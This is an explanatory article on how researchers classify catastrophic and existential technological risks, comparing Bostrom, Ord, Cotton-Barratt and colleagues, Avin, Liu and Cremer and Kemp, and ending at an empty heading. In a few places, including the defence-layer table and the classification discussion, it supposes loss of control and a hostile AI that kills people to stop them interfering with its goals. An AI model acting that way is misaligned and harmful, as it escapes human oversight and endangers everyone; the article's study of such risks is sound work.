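# How catastrophic technological risks are classified, and when to eliminate a threat or live with it

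## What counts as a catastrophic technological risk

A catastrophic technological risk is the possibility that an existing or future technology will do grave harm across the world, whether through deliberate use, accident or unforeseen side effects. Researchers use two overlapping categories. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A society can respond to either kind by trying to eliminate the source, or by keeping it and trying to make it less deadly. Much of the dispute over nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) is about which to do.

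Scientists took up the subject in earnest in 1945. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, trace it to researchers on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. That June, some of them helped advance the Franck report, which foresaw a costly nuclear arms race and opposed a surprise attack on Japan. Four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the same circle published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, later famous for its Doomsday Clock. Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a 1955 manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In 1957 Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences, which helped prepare the treaties on nuclear proliferation (1968) and biological weapons (1972). The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*,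 added technologies that did not yet exist, including machine intelligence. On 30 May 2023, leading AI scientists and the heads of major AI laboratories signed a one-sentence statement calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be "a global priority", alongside dangers of a similar scale such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They did not estimate how likely extinction was or say whether governments should treat AI as they treat nuclear arms or as they treat disease.

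### Where authors draw the lines

Definitions of a global catastrophe use different thresholds. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) deliberately leaves the threshold vague between two examples. A major earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars does not qualify, while an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million or costs 10 trillion dollars does, even if some region escapes unharmed. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) uses a much higher threshold, the death of roughly a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today.

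The gap affects how real events are classified. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the people then alive, according to estimates collected in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025). Bostrom and Cirkovic list it as a past global catastrophe, along with the Black Death and the two world wars, but it killed well under a tenth of the world's population. The US Congress defined the term without figures, and under the U.S. Code (2022) a global catastrophic risk is the risk of events grave enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

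Existential risk is defined by permanence rather than death toll. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, requires that the harm be "crushing" and affect all, or almost all, future generations. Extinction meets that test, as does a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a stable world regime that permanently blocks further development, even if it kills few people. US law uses the term only for human extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves compares several other definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the word "existential" because anyone who applies it must first judge which outcomes are as bad as extinction.

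A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe by every definition above. Yet more than seven billion people would remain, and if their descendants rebuilt, the war would not have been an existential catastrophe. Bostrom argues that one might expect recovery even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why the survivors would fail to rebuild. The war might, for example, cause famine and leave them unable to cope with the next disaster. Arnscheidt and colleagues consider it unclear whether the world could recover from a global collapse. The same war could therefore be only a global catastrophe or the start of an existential one, depending on what follows.

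The distinction matters to Bostrom even if 800 million people die either way, because future generations are also at stake. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, because only the last one also destroys every later generation. Bostrom estimates that if a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, some 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake. The strength of this argument depends on how much one cares about people who do not yet exist, as Bostrom and Cirkovic concede.

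Critics find the high bar for existential risk offensive. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that the bar puts genocides, world wars and mass enslavement in a lesser category, and that calling these endurable for humanity comes close to rationalising them. It also argues that people who commit genocide mean to change the human condition permanently, which looks a lot like a lasting loss of potential. The criticism is fair against anyone who uses "existential" to mean "important", but weaker against the narrower claim that some disasters leave nobody able to recover.

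### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The size of a disaster depends on exposure and vulnerability as well as the hazard that sets it off. If a new respiratory virus appears in one town, the virus is the hazard, the thing that can do harm. Exposure covers the people and systems it can reach, at first only the townspeople and their clinic. Vulnerability is how susceptible they are to harm, which depends on whether they have any immunity, how many hospital beds they have, and whether food and power still arrive when a third of the workforce is ill.

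Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that air travel can turn a local epidemic into a pandemic by widening exposure from one town to the world. They classify features of society that have this effect as vulnerabilities. Airlines carried about 2 billion passengers in 2000 and 4 billion in 2019, so an identical virus could spread faster and further in 2019 than in 2000. Early work on global catastrophic risk often considered only the hazard, in this case the virus, and so overlooked two ways to reduce the risk. Besides stopping the virus from emerging, people can ground flights, or build hospitals and stockpile vaccines.

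### Five test cases

Lists of global catastrophic risks largely agree. *What could go wrong?*, an online review of such lists, cites a survey of 31 books and 7 reports in which the most frequently mentioned dangers were AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, asteroids and comets, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Five technologies, only some of them on that list, are useful for testing ideas about elimination because people have treated them so differently.

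Nuclear weapons are the oldest of these dangers. Nine states hold them, and together they had about 12,500 warheads in 2023, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s. The worst scenarios involve nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities dims the sun for years and harvests fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one model in which a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, and another that predicts much less soot and milder effects.

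Engineered pathogens are viruses, bacteria or other agents that people have altered to spread more easily, kill more often or evade treatment. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits their use as weapons, but advances in biology are lowering the cost and skill needed to make one. Experts disagree widely about the extinction risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes one assessment of "extremely low" and another, by the philosopher Toby Ord, of up to 1 in 30 over the coming century.

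Ozone-depleting chemicals, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators and spray cans, harmed the world as a side effect of ordinary use. They rise into the upper atmosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys the ozone shielding life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase them out.

Mirror-image bacteria would be synthetic organisms made from mirror images of the molecules used by all known life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them. They argued that predators and immune systems would probably fail to stop the bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants.

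Advanced AI includes systems that can match or exceed people across a broad range of intellectual work, up to superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human performance in nearly all of it. Its dangers include misuse, which is harm done by people using an AI system, and loss of control, which is harm done by a system that people can no longer direct or stop. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds that research leaders are divided. A growing number expect human-level systems within decades or even years, while many think an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction is highly unlikely.

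Mirror bacteria and superintelligence can count as risks even though there is no record of past disasters from which to calculate odds. Bostrom compares the situation to a cave that may house a hungry lion. If you cannot tell, the cave is unsafe for you, even if it happens to be empty. A reassuring calculation does not settle the matter either, because it may be wrong. If analysts put the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious error, most of the remaining danger lies in the possibility of error, unless disaster would be almost as improbable when the analysis is wrong. The argument supports caution about untested technology but does not establish how much, and a critic can fairly reply that almost any imaginable disaster would count as a risk by Bostrom's test.

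### From eliminating a threat to living with it

To eliminate a threat is to bring the danger to zero or near zero, by destroying the technology, banning it, or never building it. To accommodate a threat is to let the source of danger persist and to lower its likelihood or its harm by deterrence, safeguards, adaptation or bargaining. Between these ends lie several partial measures. With a dangerous engineered virus, the range would run roughly like this:

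- Eliminate: no laboratory makes the virus, and any laboratory that holds samples destroys them.
- Restrict: a few licensed laboratories may keep it, and suppliers refuse to sell the necessary materials to anyone else.
- Contain: research continues, but only in sealed facilities, and health officials isolate any outbreak at once.
- Deter: governments threaten unacceptable retaliation against anyone who releases it.
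- Adapt: countries prepare vaccines, monitor for infections and keep spare hospital capacity.
- Accommodate: society accepts that the virus will go on existing and relies on some mixture of safeguards, threats and preparation to keep the harm tolerable.

Approaches further down the list focus less on the hazard itself and more on exposure and vulnerability. Deterrence fits this pattern least well because it targets the intentions of whoever holds the weapon. It also does nothing about a laboratory leak, since nobody chooses to cause one.

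Governments rarely stick to one approach. They have long combined restriction with deterrence in dealing with nuclear weapons, and the people who want the weapons gone have often worked for less in the meantime. When the Pugwash Conferences and Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, the committee praised their efforts to diminish the part nuclear arms play in world politics and, "in the longer run, to eliminate such arms". Restriction can achieve a good deal by itself. Beard and Bronson recall that President Kennedy expected perhaps 25 nuclear states by the end of the 1970s, but only ten have ever built the weapons, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. It is harder to say how much credit treaties deserve, since many capable states may never have wanted a bomb.

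### Why the class of a risk changes the policy

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton‐Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) sorts extinction risks by how the damage starts, how it grows to global scale and how it reaches everyone. It uses these stages because each allows a different intervention. People can prevent the disaster, respond before it spreads worldwide, or make sure that some people survive. If a danger spreads too fast for any response, people have to rely more on prevention.

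Whether humanity could recover matters even more. Pandemic influenza is terrible but survivable, so health agencies can live with the threat, watch for new strains, and fix what failed after each outbreak. Mirror bacteria might not allow a second attempt, if the biologists who raised the alarm are right, which is why they asked for a halt before the organisms existed. Bostrom and Cirkovic argue that policy on existential risks must be proactive, because nobody can learn from an extinction. They also warn that a precaution against one danger can create others and raise the overall risk. Wrongly classifying a recoverable danger as existential therefore does harm of its own, which may include preventing the development of medicines or driving research into hiding through a ban.

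## Risks sorted by outcome, cause and point of failure

Whether a danger looks recoverable depends partly on how researchers classify it. Some schemes sort risks by how a disaster would end, others by what would cause it or which safeguard would have to fail. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are useful for testing these schemes because some put them in the same class, even though they start and spread differently and call for different defences.

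### By outcome

Bostrom's 2002 typology first sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global. A risk is endurable if people can recover from the damage or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples their lives. His examples of endurable risks are car theft at the personal level, a recession at the local level and the thinning of the ozone layer at the global level. A fatal car crash is a personal terminal risk, and genocide is a local one. Global terminal risks are existential risks. Bostrom adds probability as a third dimension, and counts a risk as more serious if human action can change it.

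Because the grid sorts risks by damage, one kind of weapon can appear in several boxes. Bostrom treats all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, as an existential risk because humanity might not survive it. He does not put a smaller nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan in that category, though it could be terminal for the cities under attack. By 2013 he had relabelled the extreme corner of the grid "pan-generational" and "crushing" to include future generations explicitly.

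The 2002 paper divides the disasters in that corner into four types. Three of them depend on the idea of posthumanity, a condition in which technology has taken people far beyond present human limits.

- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- Crunches: human life goes on, but humanity permanently loses the chance to reach posthumanity.
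- Shrieks: some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow slice of what would have been possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually, irrevocably loses the things people value.

A crunch can happen without violence. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Existential risk* gives the examples of resource exhaustion and social or government pressure that ends technological development.

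Bostrom lists both nuclear war and an engineered pathogen as bangs. They come second and fifth in an order that roughly reflects how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, though he offers the order only as a basis for discussion. The label doesn't distinguish between them, though his reasons for worrying about each have little in common. With nuclear war, he points to the poorly understood effects on climate and the possibility that new arms races will produce bigger arsenals than the Cold War did. With pathogens, he worries that one "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" could make a virus that spreads unnoticed before it kills. He cites Australian researchers who altered the mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive for pest control. Their virus killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and they soon published the work openly.

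A threat's label also depends on how it turns out. A nuclear war would be a crunch if it left a few survivors in stone-age conditions and their descendants never rebuilt. Bostrom's 2013 revision deals with such cases more explicitly. It replaces bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. All four are defined by reference to technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Extinction means dying out before maturity. Stagnation covers a collapse without recovery, a cycle of repeated collapses, and a plateau short of maturity. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is irredeemably bad. In a subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity and then loses what it had gained.

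In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that Bostrom's definition counts both extinction in a nuclear war next year and a billion years of sustainable, fair life without major technological progress as existential catastrophes. Few people would see the two as comparable. Cremer and Kemp would rather study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of which futures are worth having. Someone who shares Bostrom's values can reply that a technological plateau does forfeit something enormous. But a classification that requires those values is a poor basis for a treaty between governments that do not hold them.

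Sorting risks by outcome mainly shows how much is at stake and whether anyone could recover, but it is little help in choosing a defence. A government that expects a danger to end in sudden disaster still does not know whether to spend its money guarding laboratories or missile silos.

### By cause

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord divides existential risks into natural, anthropogenic and future ones. Natural risks include asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Anthropogenic risks are dangers that people have already created, chiefly nuclear weapons, climate change and other environmental damage. Future risks include engineered pandemics and AI that does not share human goals, and the worst of these dangers depend on technology that does not yet exist.

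Sorting risks this way is useful because the classes differ greatly in size and in the quality of the evidence. Humanity has lived with asteroids and volcanoes throughout its existence, so their danger in any one century cannot be very high. Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess of no more than 0.05% per century for extinction from natural hazards. Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century, which is more than 300 times as high. An existential catastrophe need not be an extinction, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain it. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly concludes that extinction from outside threats is very unlikely, while the uncertainty about human-made threats is far greater.

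However, Ord's figure is a judgement and cannot be checked against a record of past catastrophes, as an asteroid estimate can. Cremer and Kemp doubt that his method justifies how scientific the number makes his judgement look. Estimates for the natural class are better grounded than those for the other two because natural catastrophes have happened before.

The boundaries between these categories are also open to question. "Future" describes when a danger arrives. An engineered virus would be just as anthropogenic as a hydrogen bomb, and the "future" label will stop fitting once someone builds the technology. The label "natural" also leaves out part of the cause. Cotton‐Barratt and colleagues observe that anyone who explains how an asteroid could destroy humanity must also explain why people failed to detect and deflect it. That failure may matter more to a policymaker than the asteroid's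 origin.

### By the safeguard that fails

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg sort risks by the points at which people could have stopped them. Their three layers of defence are prevention, response and resilience, which is humanity's ability to survive a global catastrophe. They put each risk in one class for each layer, based on how it gets past that layer.

| Layer | Class | How the danger gets through | Example |
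|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Natural | It begins outside human control | Asteroid strike |
| Prevention | Unseen | A small group does not know its activity is dangerous | An experiment with a wholly new technology |
| Prevention | Accident | A small group foresees the harm but does not intend it | A false alarm that starts a nuclear war |
| Prevention | Malicious | A small group wants to do widespread harm | Terrorists who release a virus |
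| Prevention | Latent | Many people do damage without knowing it | Fossil-fuel use before anyone understood the climate effect |
| Prevention | Commons | Many people know of the damage but fail to coordinate | Failure to act together on global warming |
| Prevention | Conflict | Many people do harm on purpose | War |
| Response | Large | The damage is global before anyone can react | Asteroid strike |
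| Response | Leverage | A few steps multiply the damage enormously | A nuclear launch order |
| Response | Cascading | The damage grows through many smaller steps | Epidemic |
| Resilience | Ubiquity | It is everywhere that people could live | A deadly toxin throughout the atmosphere |
| Resilience | Vector | People carry it wherever they go | A lethal virus with a long incubation period |
| Resilience | Agency | Someone or something sets out to reach everybody | A hostile machine intelligence |
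| Resilience | Habitat | The environment can no longer support people | Years without harvests |
| Resilience | Capability | Survivors lose an ability they need in the long run | Collapse without recovery |

The line between small and large groups lies somewhere around 100,000 to a million people, though most plausible cases fall well to one side of it. A danger can change class as knowledge improves. The chemicals that thinned the ozone layer were a latent risk while their makers and users didn't know about the damage. Once scientists had explained it, the risk became a commons problem, because the remaining difficulty was getting everyone to stop making and using the chemicals.

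The classes are useful because each suggests its own remedies. Regular searches for unknown hazards help against unseen and latent risks. Fail-safe designs, safety rules and compulsory insurance help against accidents, and in some cases people may do better to give up an accident-prone technology for a safer one. Giving up the technology is elimination in the full sense, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention as one tool among several. Restricting access to dangerous information works against malicious groups, whatever weapon they plan to use.

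The classes apply to scenarios rather than to technologies, as two of the paper's nuclear examples show. In one, a faulty early-warning system leads a nuclear power to launch what it wrongly believes is retaliation, and nuclear winter follows. This is an accident that scales by leverage and kills through the habitat. In the other, a conventional war between proxies escalates to nuclear weapons, civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills the survivors. The classes here are conflict, leverage and capability. Better warning systems would prevent the accident but would do much less about the escalation. A terrorist release of an engineered virus is malicious, cascading and vector, so it shares no class with either nuclear case. The paper classifies an AI that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals as unseen, leverage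 and agency, which overlaps with the nuclear cases only at the response layer, through leverage.

### The arithmetic of three layers

To cause extinction, a danger has to get past all three defences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability as a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe within some period, such as the years to 2100. If it does, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction.

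Take an engineered virus and some invented numbers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it escapes and starts an outbreak, a 10% chance that the outbreak then becomes a global catastrophe, and a 1% chance that the global catastrophe kills everyone. The chance of extinction is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. Now halve any one of the factors:

- Better laboratory security cuts c to 10%: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000.
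- Faster detection and isolation cut g to 5%: 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000.
- Shelters and stockpiles cut e to 0.5%: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 1 in 10,000.

Halving any one factor halves the risk of extinction, so the authors advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times for a given amount of money. Absolute changes are a bad guide, because cutting e from 1% to 0.5% halves the risk, while cutting c from 20% to 19.5% lowers it by only a fortieth.

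Some factors are very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the disaster will almost certainly be global, so g is close to 100% and money spent on response achieves little. Deflecting the asteroid or securing food supplies afterwards makes more sense.

The authors recommend spending on all three layers if each has a fair chance of working and the budget is large enough, because returns diminish within each layer. Suppose halving any layer's risk factor costs 1 million dollars the first time and 2 million the second. With 3 million, a government can halve one factor twice and cut the risk to a quarter, or halve all three factors once and cut it to an eighth. With only 1 million, it has to choose one layer.

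Halving c, g or e reduces the risk of extinction equally, but not the risk of a global catastrophe. In the virus example, the chance of a global catastrophe is c × g, or 1 in 50. Halving c or g lowers it to 1 in 100. Halving e doesn't change it, because shelters save a remnant of humanity but not the hundreds of millions who die first. People who care chiefly about global catastrophes therefore have a stronger reason to favour prevention and response than the extinction formula suggests.

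Elimination means driving c to zero or close to it. Accommodation can act on any of the factors. Deterrence leaves the weapons in place but is meant to lower c, while vaccines and quarantine lower g. A ban that works only partly can increase the risk of extinction. Suppose a ban on the virus cuts c from 20% to 1%, but governments then neglect their health systems and stockpiles because the threat appears to be over. If g rises to 50% and e to 10%, the chance of extinction becomes 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000, which is higher than before the ban. These numbers are also invented, and governments could avoid the problem by keeping up their other defences.

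The multiplication is valid because g and e are conditional probabilities, but changing one factor may change the others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave such interactions out. Travel restrictions, for example, might slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. A single shock can also weaken several defences at once. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife after a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there. The congestion forced aircraft to taxi on the runway, which removed their usual separation from planes taking off. A regional war could similarly weaken the world's defences by destroying cooperation between governments, even if the war itself came nowhere near causing extinction.

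### By what breaks and how the damage spreads

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, proposed a more detailed scheme for disasters that could kill a significant part of humanity. It sorts each scenario by the critical system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and the human failure to prevent or limit it.

A critical system is one whose disruption beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The classification arranges these systems in levels, from physical and biogeochemical ones through cells, organs and whole organisms to ecosystems and, at the top, technology-dependent systems such as food supply and health care. Harm can spread through global natural processes such as winds and ocean currents, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or through replicators,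 which are things that copy themselves. Replicators include viruses, computer worms and ideas that encourage people to pass them on. Failures of prevention can lie with individuals, with relations between people, with institutions, or beyond any single institution.

A pandemic could start with an accidental release from a research laboratory. The critical systems affected would include the anatomical systems that the infection attacks in each patient. The pathogen is a biological replicator, and it also spreads by air, by water and above all through airports and other transport hubs. Prevention may have failed because a technician lacked the skill to handle the sample or misjudged the danger. The laboratory may have been short of staff or have rewarded speed over care, and national or international bodies may have failed to monitor it or enforce their rules.

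A pandemic that began on a farm because a government had underfunded its veterinary services could look identical on the first two dimensions. Only the failures, and therefore the remedy, would differ. Yet Avin and colleagues leave this third dimension out of their table comparing eight scenarios, explaining that it would split each scenario into many finer ones. This omission is the scheme's chief practical weakness, because the human failures are often the easiest part to correct.

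The table nonetheless groups dangers that sorting by cause would separate. An asteroid, a supervolcano and a nuclear war could each fill the sky with dust or smoke, block sunlight and starve people around the world, so a way of producing food without sunlight would help against all three. Helping against all three does not by itself show that it deserves more money than disarmament or asteroid deflection. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that a measure that works against several risks still has to be judged on probability, effectiveness and cost.

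Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard the two classifications as complementary. They count 45 critical systems in Avin's scheme and consider its detail useful for finding weak points that many risks share. Their own coarser classes are better at separating dangers that damage the same systems but require different policies, such as natural and engineered pandemics.

### Starting from vulnerability

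All the schemes so far start with a disaster and trace its consequences. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024; first version 2018) argue that this gives too much weight to the hazard. They express existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure, and contend that a modest hazard could bring down a civilisation that is fragile enough. They note that historical collapses were often slow and had several causes, and they use "boring" for an apocalypse in which no single spectacular event causes the deaths.

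One classification divides vulnerabilities and exposures into four parallel types each. Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human on Earth, such as the need for food, air and light. The other three correspond to ideas in law. A passive vulnerability results from omission, like the lack of any system to warn of supervolcanoes. An active one results from negligence, as when farmers everywhere plant the same few staple crops, all of which an engineered plant disease could destroy. An intentional vulnerability is one that somebody maintains for a purpose. Exposures can be ontological, indirect, direct or intentional, depending on how deliberately a society puts itself, or the natural world it relies on, within reach of a hazard.

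Nuclear weapons are the clearest cases of intentional exposure. The United States keeps its missiles ready to launch on a warning of attack, although its sensors can err, because readiness strengthens deterrence. Liu and colleagues quote the economist Kenneth Boulding, who reasoned that if the chance of nuclear weapons going off were zero, "they would not deter anybody". They class the possession of nuclear and infectious biological weapons for deterrence as intentional exposure. On this view, some of the danger is part of the policy, and better engineering alone cannot remove it.

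People also accept exposure for ordinary reasons. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans, knowing that the city would remain unsafe. Liu and colleagues do not condemn the residents who returned. History, identity and livelihood matter, and governments also weigh them against safety.

This approach widens the choice of remedies. Even when a hazard is hard to remove, a society can diversify its crops, repair its institutions or regain public trust while others work on the hazard. Liu and colleagues suggest that adaptation may even be preferable to mitigation for structural weaknesses. They also warn that an attractive technical fix, such as more vaccine factories, could lead politicians to believe they have solved the problem. *No Place to Hide* takes a similar approach, comparing how well different regions would withstand nuclear war, pandemics,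 large cyberattacks and several other disasters. It finds that no place is resilient against everything, and that isolation helps in some disasters but hurts in others. Australia does best across the widest range, but even Australia would depend on continued trade and cooperation.

The argument has two problems. The formula resembles that of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, but its terms have no units. Halving the chance that an outbreak becomes global has a clear meaning, whereas "half as vulnerable" has no agreed meaning, so the equation works more as a checklist than as a calculation. The historical evidence is also limited, because past collapses ended particular societies but left the species intact. Liu and colleagues reply that societies which once rose and fell separately now form a single connected system, so a collapse today could reach much further. This makes the danger plausible,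 but they don't estimate how likely a slow collapse is to become permanent.

### The dispute over threat-based models

Cremer and Kemp take the criticism of hazard-centred work further. They accuse the tradition of Bostrom and Ord, which they call the techno-utopian approach, of equating risk with hazard. Researchers in this tradition pick a few threats, such as AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, and ask whether each could kill everyone or destroy humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp think this is the wrong question because hazards interact with each other and with weak points in society, and a failure in one place can set off others.

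Their examples are dangers that such a test would miss. A volcanic eruption much smaller than a supervolcano's could do catastrophic damage if it struck critical infrastructure. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet does not look like a global threat in itself, but if a war or solar storm stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had offset would return rapidly. Cremer and Kemp prefer the approach of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, which considers hazard, vulnerability, exposure and response (the harm that a remedy may do).

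They also argue that looking for a single cause of extinction favours speculation. A researcher can tell a complete story about a future AI that kills everybody because there is little evidence to contradict it, whereas decades of data constrain any story about the climate. They see this as one reason the field gives some poorly evidenced risks priority over well-documented ones. They suggest that researchers instead ask how much a process raises the overall likelihood of extinction, and by what plausible paths.

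The literature that Cremer and Kemp criticise already contained parts of an answer. Ord allows for "risk factors", conditions that raise existential risk without directly causing a catastrophe, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say it is an open question whether reducing these factors does more good than tackling specific threats. Cremer and Kemp find the line between a direct risk and a factor arbitrary, since drawing it requires knowledge of society that nobody has. Yet answering their preferred question requires the same knowledge. Estimating how much inequality or a warmer climate adds to the probability of extinction means tracing how one could lead to the other, which will involve at least as much guesswork as a scenario involving a single weapon.

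Defenders of hazard-based work can also cite Liu and colleagues, who concede that vulnerability hardly matters for a few extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. Speculative hazards can deserve attention even when they turn out to be imaginary. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but checking was worth the trouble. Cremer and Kemp agree that hazards need study and that some speculation is unavoidable. Their criticism works best against ranking threats by whether each could wipe out humanity on its own, and is a much weaker argument for abandoning lists of threats.

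### Nuclear war and engineered pandemics compared

The schemes disagree about whether these two dangers belong together. Both could vary in scale, and the table assumes the severe versions.

| Scheme | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's grid | Global, terminal | Global, terminal | No |
| Bostrom's 2002 types | Bang, or crunch if survivors never recover | Bang, or crunch if survivors never recover | No |
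| Bostrom's 2013 types | Extinction or permanent stagnation | Extinction or permanent stagnation | No |
| Ord | Anthropogenic | Future | Yes, by date |
| Cotton‐Barratt and colleagues: origin | Accident or conflict | Malicious or accident | Partly |
| Cotton‐Barratt and colleagues: scaling | Leverage | Cascading | Yes |
| Cotton‐Barratt and colleagues: endgame | Habitat or capability | Vector | Yes |
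| Avin and colleagues | Food supply fails as smoke spreads through the air | Human bodies fail as a replicator spreads through travel | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Intentional vulnerability and exposure | Intentional exposure if a weapon, indirect if from civilian research | Partly |

Cremer and Kemp have no row because they offer no classes of their own, only a different question to put to every danger.

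Bostrom's schemes cannot separate nuclear war from an epidemic, since he sorts only by the result. Ord's can, but knowing whether a danger is old or new gives little guidance on what to do. It is more useful to compare how the damage grows. A nuclear war can go from a decision by a few people to global destruction in a handful of steps, which leaves hardly any time to respond once it begins. Any response has to focus on those few steps, for instance by making it harder to launch on a false alarm. An epidemic spreads from person to person, so health officials get many chances to interrupt it. The earlier they act, the more each intervention achieves, unless the virus has a long incubation period and has already spread everywhere before anyone falls ill.

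Survivors' needs would also differ. After a nuclear winter they would mainly need food, and a remote community without food stores could starve along with everyone else. In a pandemic the same community might be safe as long as nobody visited. A virus would have to reach submarine crews and isolated peoples to cause extinction directly, so some researchers doubt that purpose-built shelters would add much protection.

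The contrast narrows when the pathogen is a state weapon. Liu and colleagues place an infectious biological weapon held for deterrence in the same class as a nuclear warhead, because a government has chosen to keep the hazard available. If the pathogen leaked or someone used it, it would still spread as in any other epidemic. The threat would therefore require both arms negotiations like those over warheads and a medical response like that to influenza.

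## Risks sorted by how a technology creates the danger

Enriching uranium takes a state, or something close to one, while a skilled student might one day be able to make a dangerous virus. That difference affects which defences can work, even if the two weapons would kill the same number of people. Three classifications are based on such differences, and each recommends a strategy for each of its classes. Their advice about the same technology often conflicts.

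### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm or mix harm with good. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far by luck rather than by special care.

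Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes both reactors and bombs possible, in 1933. In the imagined world, he could not have kept the method secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, expelled students would have wondered what it was hiding, and some would have worked it out. Bostrom thinks one of the more hopeful outcomes is that, after a few cities were destroyed, governments would have confiscated glass and batteries and raided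 homes to find them.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has by then sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

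The semi-anarchic default condition is the present state of the world, and it has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. No state can watch its people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that almost everyone strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
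- Diverse motives. Many people and governments act for money, power or convenience, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

### Four types of vulnerability

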